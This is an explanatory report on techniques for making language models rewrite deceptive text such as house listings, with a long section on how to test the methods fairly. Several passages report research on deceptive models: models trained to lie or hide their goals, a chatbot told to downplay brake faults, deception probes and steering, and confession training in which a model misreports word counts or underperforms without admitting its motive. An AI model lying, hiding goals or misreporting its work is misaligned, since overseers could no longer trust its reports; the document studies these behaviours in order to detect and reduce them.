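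A developer can also train a model on examples of honesty from unrelated subjects. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Claude models in five situations where the models said things they apparently knew to be false. In one training example, a chatbot instructed to play down safety faults in cars tells a driver that grinding brakes are normal. When the driver asks whether the advice was honest, the chatbot admits that it wasn't.

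This training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that called for honesty raised it to 65%, the best result. The relative effectiveness of training and prompting varied. For a model trained to hide its goals, the honesty rate was 36% with the training and only 10% with prompting.

Three of those five situations involved models that the researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and this trained dishonesty may differ from ordinary dishonesty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying Chinese models that give false answers on censored topics. General honesty training and few-shot prompts were among the most reliable remedies, but no technique removed all the false answers.

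Honesty training might therefore help a reviser that recognises a medical myth but would otherwise leave it alone.

### Editors trained on paired texts

A model trained on pairs of faulty and repaired texts repairs new faulty texts without instructions. This approach is older than prompting large models. The Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, which Reid Pryzant and colleagues released in 2019, pairs biased Wikipedia sentences with editors' replacements.

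*AutoJourn*, the news-writing system, uses two small editors trained on that corpus. In its tests, they reduced a detector's bias scores by 82% and 85%. The reduction rose to 91.5% when a prompted GPT model also rewrote the sentences that the better editor had failed to fix. The prompted model therefore seems useful for hard cases, although a lower score is almost guaranteed if the same detector decides which sentences need a second attempt. A lower score may also reflect less obvious wording rather than less bias, as it did with the conspiracy tweets.

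The editors' output scored about 0.96 out of 1 on a measure of wording shared with the neutral reference sentences. But an unedited copy would probably score well too, as with the Wikipedia sentences discussed earlier.

For comparison, *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025) tested three GPT-4o mini prompts for removing bias from news, and people judged the rewrites from each prompt significantly less biased. The two studies used different texts and measures, so they don't show which method is better.

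Research on detoxification, or rewriting abusive text politely, offers a more direct comparison. Early researchers had few pairs of abusive texts and polite rewrites to train on, so they mostly used methods that didn't need them. In 2022, models trained on a crowdsourced English collection of pairs outperformed most of those methods. Other languages still had few pairs, and one multilingual collection had only 400 public pairs per language.

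*SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2025) used prompted models to fill this gap. Nine open models, given a few examples, rewrote toxic comments in German, French, Spanish and Russian. The researchers scored each rewrite for low toxicity and for similarity to the original, multiplied the two scores and kept the best rewrites. Multiplying gives low scores both to copies, which are still toxic, and to refusals, which don't resemble the original. The final collection had 16,000 pairs.

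Editors trained on these pairs outperformed every few-shot model in the comparison. A student model can beat its teachers here because it trains only on their best outputs. The advantage may be partly artificial, however, because the pairs were selected for similarity and low toxicity, which also made up two of the three parts of the test score. The prompted models' answers were not selected this way.

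Training a model to rewrite deceptive text would be harder than training it to rewrite insults. A model can often make an insult polite from the text alone, but the best rewrite of "close to the station" gives the walking time, which has to come from a source such as a map. If a developer trained the model on such rewrites without supplying the source, it would learn that good rewrites contain walking times, and it would probably make them up. The developer would have to include the evidence in the training pairs, or use only rewrites that can be made from the text alone.

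Specialised training can also fail on unfamiliar material, and the clearest evidence comes from detection. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) argues for training over prompting for clinical notes. But Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to recognise some types of lie and tested them on others. On familiar types, AUROC (0.5 is chance) rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70–0.75, and larger models with a simple prompt often did better. The detectors seemed to have learned the surface features of each type of lie.

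A trained editor therefore makes most sense for a large supply of similar texts, such as millions of house listings. It would be cheap to run, but someone would have to check it again before using it on car advertisements.

### Reading deception from a model's activity

A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that estimates from these numbers whether the model is being deceptive.

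Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built probes by giving a model the same unfinished fact twice, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". One version came with an instruction to be honest and the other with an instruction to be deceptive. Because the words of the fact are identical, any difference in the activations should reflect the instruction. The simplest probe uses the difference between the averages:

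> deception direction = average activations when told to deceive − average activations when told to be honest

> deception score = new activations · deception direction

The dot means multiplying each pair of matching numbers and adding the results. Logistic regression, a common alternative, learns the weights that best separate the two groups.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5%. The researchers then tested probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B.

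| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| General instructions about honesty and deception | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all ten collections | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each collection | 0.797 |

The general probe's scores ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. It scored almost perfectly in a game where the model had to lie convincingly. The 0.374 came from cases where a model was under pressure to deny facts it could otherwise state correctly. In those cases, the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same answers.

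The 0.797 average is optimistic because the researchers chose the best probe for each collection after seeing the results. In a separate test with artificial examples of 16 known kinds of deception, the probe designed for each kind beat the general one for 12 kinds but was among the three best probes for only eight. Matching the probe to the deception seems to help if the developer knows what kind to expect.

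Probes also raise false alarms. The general probe flagged a lot of fiction, and it flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suggest the probe may have been reacting to the spokesperson's failure to protect the company.

Asking a model to detect lies often works as well as using a probe. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models that judged quoted conversations for lies had an average AUROC of 0.82, which rose to 0.88 after honesty training. They gave up on probes after poor early results, but Casademunt and colleagues found that probes were an alternative to prompting that took less compute. These comparisons remain uncertain because Cooney, Africa and Irving report in *Did you lie?* that many models built for such tests don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

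The bigger problem for the house listing is that these probes are designed to detect a model's own intention to deceive. A model that is only reading the listing has no such intention, and the probes cannot be used on the human agent who wrote it. A probe for false statements might still detect a false claim if the model represents it as false.

### Steering the model while it writes

Steering uses the same kind of direction to change a model's behaviour. A program subtracts a multiple of the deception direction from the activations as the model writes:

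> new activations = old activations − strength × deception direction

In Luikham (2026), *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Llama-3.1-70B received scenarios that contained a fact and a reason to hide it, much like a sales chatbot that knows about the flood. A model judge gave its answers without steering an average omission score of 49.7 out of 100. Steering with a direction taken from instructed deception reduced the score to 17.4, and a direction taken from spontaneous deception reduced it to 14.0.

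Steering also worked on invented facts. With the direction from instructed deception, 96.55% of the answers that had contained fabrications became honest. The percentages match a sample of only 29 answers, and random directions made 35% honest, so disturbing the model in any direction accounts for part of the effect. The judge also sometimes wrongly counted an answer as an omission because it left out details that the question didn't call for.

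Stronger steering made the text less coherent. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) likewise found that too much steering produces degenerate text, and that steering one behaviour can change others. A reviser steered away from deception might therefore become more verbose or more likely to refuse, so developers would have to test for these side effects.

A good probe doesn't necessarily provide a good direction for steering. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better at detecting deception, while the difference between average activations was better at changing it. In Luikham's experiment, directions taken from the activations just before an answer steered best, even though those activations predicted uninstructed deception with only 53% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

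None of these experiments steered a model while it repaired someone else's text. Steering might make a reviser less likely to invent a detail such as a ten-minute walk, but it requires access to the model's activations, which outside developers don't have for most commercial models.

### Training a model to report its own dishonesty

A model can also give its usual answer and then report separately on what was wrong with it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. After each answer, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, reports whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainty. A separate reward depends only on the honesty of this report. Admitting to a fault never lowers the reward for the original answer, so the training gives the model little incentive to hide it.

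In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its first sentence "(12)", although the sentence had 11 words. In its confession, the model wrote that the counts were wrong.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it didn't confess to depends on how often it broke the instructions. If it did so in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

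*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports later results from OpenAI. After an improved version of the training, models that had misbehaved were clearly more likely to say that their misbehavior had made them fail an objective. Results got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because of borderline cases in which the model admitted to wrong answers but not to its motive. Confessions were often less informative than monitoring a model's written reasoning, but sometimes more informative.

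Confessions would be useful for checking a reviser, which could report that it had added a walking time the listing didn't contain. But OpenAI notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour and don't prevent it, so another step would have to remove the invented figure. The model also tends to miss faults that come from real confusion, which is a likely cause of bad rewrites.

It is less clear whether confession training would help a model judge the agent's original listing. Barak and colleagues say they don't yet know whether confessions are more accurate for a model's own answers than for another model's. Without special training, models seem to find it easier to judge a conversation as an outsider. Hopkins and colleagues found that models were better at spotting lies when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked about themselves.

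### Deleting, refusing and labelling

Deletion can be the best choice for training data, where no single document matters much. Deleting everything that the detector in the earlier example flagged would reduce the share of deceptive passages from 5% to about 1.2%, but it would also remove a tenth of the honest ones. Deletion also avoids the risk that a reviser will make a conspiracy theory sound reasonable. The honest passages lost wouldn't be a random sample, though, because a detector that reacts to loaded words would flag many honest reports that quote them.

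Deleting individual words is more precise but needs a reliable way to choose them. Moskovskiy and colleagues describe a simple detoxification method that removes every word on a fixed list of insults. No such list could work for deception, because a phrase that misleads in one listing, such as "close to the station", is accurate for a house three minutes away.

Refusal is appropriate when a real estate agent asks a chatbot to write a listing that conceals a flood. The chatbot then produces no deceptive text, although the agent can still write one. If the listing already exists, refusing to rewrite it leaves the buyer with the deceptive original.

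A label marks a possible problem without changing the original text. *AutoJourn*, for example, highlights sentences that its detector classifies as biased, shows the type of bias and the detector's confidence, and offers a neutral version that the user can accept or ignore. A mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken deletion, because the reader can still see the words and disagree with the label.

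But if most flags are wrong, as in the example above, readers will soon ignore them. A general warning also leaves the reader to work out what is misleading. Even the revisers in the headline experiment usually failed to do that without an explanation. For example, "The agent gives no walking time" would help a buyer more than "This listing may be misleading".

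## How to compare the methods fairly

The studies discussed so far used different texts, models and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. To find out whether a rule prompt, a pipeline or a trained editor can replace the one-line instruction, someone would have to run all four on the same texts.

### Better, or no worse and cheaper

Two claims could justify replacing the one-line instruction with a new method, and they need different tests. The first is that the new method leaves readers less misled. The second is that it does about as well and either costs less or does less damage to honest texts.

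The usual significance test checks whether chance could explain a difference between methods. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns against the common practice of calling methods equally good when chance could explain the difference, because a test with too few cases produces the same result. To support a "no worse" claim, the tester first has to state a margin, the largest loss that wouldn't matter in practice. The confidence interval then has to rule out any larger loss.

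Medical researchers use this approach, called a non-inferiority test, to evaluate gentler or cheaper treatments. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The margin was 8 percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the gentler treatment passed because the whole interval was within the margin.

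*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sensibly calls a method more efficient only if it passes the non-inferiority test and a 95% interval shows that it uses less of some resource. A tester can treat "safer" the same way, by requiring an interval that shows less damage to honest texts.

The table shows how to interpret some possible results when the margin is 5 points. Each interval is for the new method's success rate minus that of the one-line instruction.

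| 95% interval, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +3 to +15 | Better |
| −3 to +6 | No worse by more than the margin, but not shown to be better |
| −4 to −1 | Worse, but by less than the margin |
| −9 to +4 | Too uncertain to support either claim |

A loss of 5 points might be acceptable for kitchen dates but not for floods. The margin, or largest acceptable loss, must also be smaller than the benefit of the one-line instruction. If that instruction's success rate is only 4 points higher than a plain paraphrase's, a method no better than the paraphrase could pass with a margin of 5.

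The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results. *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in models that use software tools, reports that several differences fell within 7 points. But a reviewer suggested that margin after the main results were known, so *PRISM* rightly calls the finding exploratory.

### Choosing the texts

The test texts should include false statements, true but misleading phrases, omissions and misleading arrangements, and the tester should know the facts for each. The tester should write the reader questions and the answer key before producing any rewrites. The tester should also report results separately for each kind of deception, because a method could repair most false statements and no omissions.

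The test also needs honest texts, including some that look suspicious. One way to get them is to pair the same listing with two sets of facts, such as a 25-minute walk to the station and a three-minute one. A reviser with the facts should correct the listing in the first case and leave it alone in the second.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses a similar design, pairing flawed items with valid twins. Its results also show that small samples can establish little. With a different prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 18 of the 20 flawed items in one group instead of 15, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −7 to +37 percentage points.

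The texts should come from many sources. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) compared sets of 100 maths problems. The score typically varied by 2.7 points between sets when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. The effect was much weaker for programming tasks from the same software project, so its size depends on how similar the items from one source are. Listings by one estate agent may be very similar.

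### Seven conditions

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Original text | Shows what readers believe without any rewriting |
| Plain paraphrase | Shows the effect of rewording alone |
| One-line instruction | The method to beat |
| Rule prompt | Adds definitions, rules or examples |
| Critique-revision | Adds a written diagnosis |
| Checked pipeline | Adds limits and checks on each edit |
| Evidence-based revision | Adds a search for missing facts |

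The plain paraphrase is necessary because models often change a text's meaning even when told to keep it. Rewriting can also make a text more positive, as *CLEAR* (2025) notes, or distort the certainty of its claims, which *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines. Any of these changes could affect what buyers believe, even if the prompt didn't ask for a more honest listing.

In the earlier example, a change of tone reduced the buyer's distance from the truth from 2.67 to 2.47. Suppose the one-line instruction produces that change, and a plain paraphrase reduces the distance to 2.50. Rewording alone then accounts for 0.17 of the improvement, and the request to reduce deception adds only 0.03.

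A suitable prompt would be "Reword this listing throughout, but keep every claim, number and qualification." This is a shorter version of a paraphrasing prompt in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026). The tester shouldn't discard paraphrases that change the meaning despite this instruction, because the control measures unintended changes too.

Two further checks show whether the test itself works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and positive controls, which have a known effect. For rewriting, the null test could compare two runs of the one-line instruction, and the positive control could be a listing repaired by a person who knows the facts. If the repaired listing doesn't improve buyers' beliefs, the reader test is too insensitive to compare the methods.

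### What to hold constant

Every condition should use the same version of the same model with the same settings. These settings include the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to get steadier results, because this also changes the model's behaviour.

All the methods should also be given the same evidence. If evidence-based revision can read the council's flood report and the one-line instruction can't, the comparison mostly measures the value of the report. The tester should add a version of the one-line instruction with the retrieved evidence pasted below the listing. If this version does as well as evidence-based revision, the benefit came from the search rather than the revision procedure.

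The methods should also be compared at equal computing budgets. A checked pipeline might call the model ten times for each listing. For the same money, the one-line instruction could produce several rewrites, from which a model picks the best. If the pipeline beats a single call to the one-line instruction but not this version, its advantage may come from the extra computation. The test should still include the single-call version, because most people use it.

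### Developing the prompts

The web-page study used the same designs to develop and test its rules. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI evaluation bodies, calls this kind of overlap one of the most common and consequential mistakes in model testing. It recommends three separate sets of items: a handful for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning prompts, and 20–30% for the final test. It adds that the absolute numbers usually matter more than the percentages. The guidance is mainly about testing models' capabilities, but the reason for separating the sets applies equally to rewriting.

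The split between pilot and held-out sets should keep texts from the same source together. Qiu first divided maths problems within each difficulty level and later found that most of the pilot questions also appeared in the held-out set in another version. For listings, all texts by one agent should go into the same set.

Using separate test texts also keeps developers from mistaking a lucky prompt for a good one. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good prompts on 200 passages, and each pair of prompts gets different results on 21% of the passages. By chance alone, the best-scoring prompt will look about 3.5 percentage points better than it is. The one-line instruction should get a similar amount of tuning, or the comparison will favour the method that was tuned most.

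### Sensitivity to wording

Two one-line instructions, such as "Make this less deceptive" and "Rewrite this so that it doesn't mislead anyone", may give different results. Researchers disagree about how much such differences matter. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points. But *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and attributed much of the reported sensitivity to prompts to rigid scoring, which marks correct answers wrong if they use unexpected words.

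These findings may be compatible if most rewordings of a prompt make little difference but an occasional bad one ruins the result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives an example. On a multiple-choice test, four wordings of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many responses to be cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

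A tester should write perhaps three to five versions of each prompt and report the average and range of the results. Adding more passages doesn't help if the result depends on one unusual wording of the prompt.

### Readers, raters and judges

The main outcome should be what readers believe after reading a listing. Each reader should see only one version of a listing, because someone who learns about the flood from one version will still know about it when reading the next. The tester can divide readers into seven groups and rotate the conditions, so that every group sees every listing once and every condition equally often.

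Human raters and model judges can use the list of facts to check for lost content and added errors. They shouldn't know which method produced a text. Shuffling the texts and removing labels helps, but it may be impossible to hide the method completely, since a phrase such as "no date given" strongly suggests that the reviser had a rule prompt.

A model judge should come from a different family from the reviser, because *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favour text from their own model family. Hiding the models' identities is not enough, since *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that this removed only about 8% of the judges' bias towards their own answers.

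Using several judges is better still. In one of Messing's safety tests, differences related to the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall result. However, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges gave only about as much information as two independent ones, because they made many of the same mistakes. Testers should therefore check a sample of the verdicts against human verdicts, even if all the judges agree.

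The wording of the judge's prompt can also affect the verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tried two equivalent prompts on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed on several of them. The tester should choose the judge's prompt before the final comparison and keep it the same throughout.

### A worked comparison

In this invented example, a tester compares the one-line instruction (A) with a rule prompt (B) on 200 deceptive passages. A rewrite succeeds if most of its readers answer every important question correctly.

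| | A succeeds | A fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B succeeds** | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| **B fails** | 12 | 58 | 70 |
| **Total** | 112 | 88 | 200 |

B succeeds on 65% of the passages and A on 56%, a gain of 9 points. To see how uncertain this is, give each passage a score of +1 if only B succeeds, −1 if only A succeeds, and 0 otherwise:

> gain = (30 − 12) ÷ 200 = 0.09

> standard error = √(((30 + 12) ÷ 200 − 0.09²) ÷ 200) ≈ 0.032

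> 95% interval = 0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.032 ≈ 0.03 to 0.15

The gain is probably between 3 and 15 points. The exact McNemar test, which uses only the 42 passages where the methods differ, gives a p-value of about 0.008.

The calculation is more precise than comparing 65% with 56% because it takes into account that both methods worked on the same passages. If the tester had treated the results as coming from two unrelated sets of 200 passages, the interval would have run from about −0.5 to 18.5 points, and B might have seemed no better than A.

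*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that intervals of this kind are often too narrow with fewer than a few hundred cases. In this example, though, a simple Bayesian calculation gives almost the same answer. The problem is more serious for rare events. If B damages none of 100 honest texts, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as though B could never damage one. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 0% to 3.7%.

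Showing that B is no worse than A can take many more passages than showing a 9-point gain. Suppose A and B are equally good but get different results on 21% of passages. By Miller's sample-size formula, a test with a 5-point margin would need about 660 passages for an 80% chance of success, and a test with a 2-point margin would need about 4,100.

Testing several methods also creates more chances of a lucky result. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends correcting for this. When four alternatives are compared with the one-line instruction, a common correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125, and B's p-value of 0.008 meets that threshold. If the tester also analysed three kinds of deception separately, the 12 tests would lower the threshold to about 0.004, and B's advantage would no longer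 be significant.

The 9-point gain covers only deceptive texts, not honest ones. Suppose B damages 8% of honest texts and A damages 3%. Among 1,000 texts, 50 of them deceptive, B would repair four or five more texts than A but damage about 48 more. If a repair and a damaged text count equally, B is better only when more than about 36% of the texts are deceptive. A single score that combined reader beliefs, lost content, added errors and damage to honest texts would hide this trade-off.

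### Five outputs from one passage

A model can rewrite the same text differently each time, so it makes sense to collect several rewrites. But they don't count as separate cases. For example, if a listing omits a flood and the model has no outside facts, every rewrite will probably omit it too.

Suppose the 200 results above came from 40 passages with five outputs each. The number of independent cases they are worth depends on ρ, the correlation between results from the same passage:

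> effective number of cases = total results ÷ (1 + (outputs per passage − 1) × ρ)

The 200 results count as 200 independent cases if ρ is 0, but only 40 if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.6, they count as 200 ÷ 3.4, or about 59, and the interval for the gain, which was 3 to 15 points, widens to about −2.5 to 20.5 points. B's apparent advantage could then easily be due to chance.

Miller averages the outputs for each passage, then calculates the standard error across passages. When several passages come from the same source, the calculation should group them by source. In one of Miller's examples with real data, ignoring these groups made the standard error three times too small.

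Repeated outputs still help by reducing the noise from the model's own inconsistency. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten reduced the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this kind of noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions when comparing two models on the same test. All of Wang's data came from tests with right and wrong answers, so this finding may not hold for rewriting.

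Forty listings are a small sample of all listings, no matter how many outputs the tester collects. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a fixed set of items from performance on similar items in general, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. Someone choosing a method for new listings needs to know how it performs on similar items in general.

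### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A detector's score falls but readers' beliefs don't change | The rewrite removed suspicious wording and kept the false impression |
| A method beats the original but not the plain paraphrase | Rewording alone explains the improvement |
| Readers' average accuracy rises but they still expect a dry house | Easy corrections are hiding a serious omission |
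| The gain shrinks on new texts | The prompt suits only the texts used to develop it |
| The gain depends on one wording of the prompt | The result doesn't apply to that type of prompt in general |
| Only judges from the reviser's family prefer the rewrite | The judges may be biased towards familiar writing |
| Evidence-based revision wins only when the other methods lack its facts | The facts helped, not the revision procedure |
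| More deceptive texts improve, but more honest texts lose accurate content | The method over-edits |
| The interval is narrow but there are few passages | The tester may have counted repeated outputs as separate cases |
| A report describes two methods as equal because p is above 0.05 | The test may have been too small to find a difference |
| Two runs of the same prompt differ significantly | The analysis probably underestimates the noise |
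| A repair by someone who knows the facts doesn't improve readers' beliefs | The reader test is too insensitive or asks the wrong questions |
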